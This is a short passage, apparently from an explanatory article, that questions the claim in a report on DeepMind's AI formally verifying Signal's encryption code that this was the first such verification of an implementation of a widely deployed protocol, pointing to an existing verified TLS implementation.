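A broader version of the claim is harder to defend. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, DeepMind called this the first formal verification, by any method, of an implementation of a widely deployed protocol. That wording requires only the protocol, not the implementation, to be widely deployed. TLS is widely deployed, and BERT13 is a verified implementation of it.
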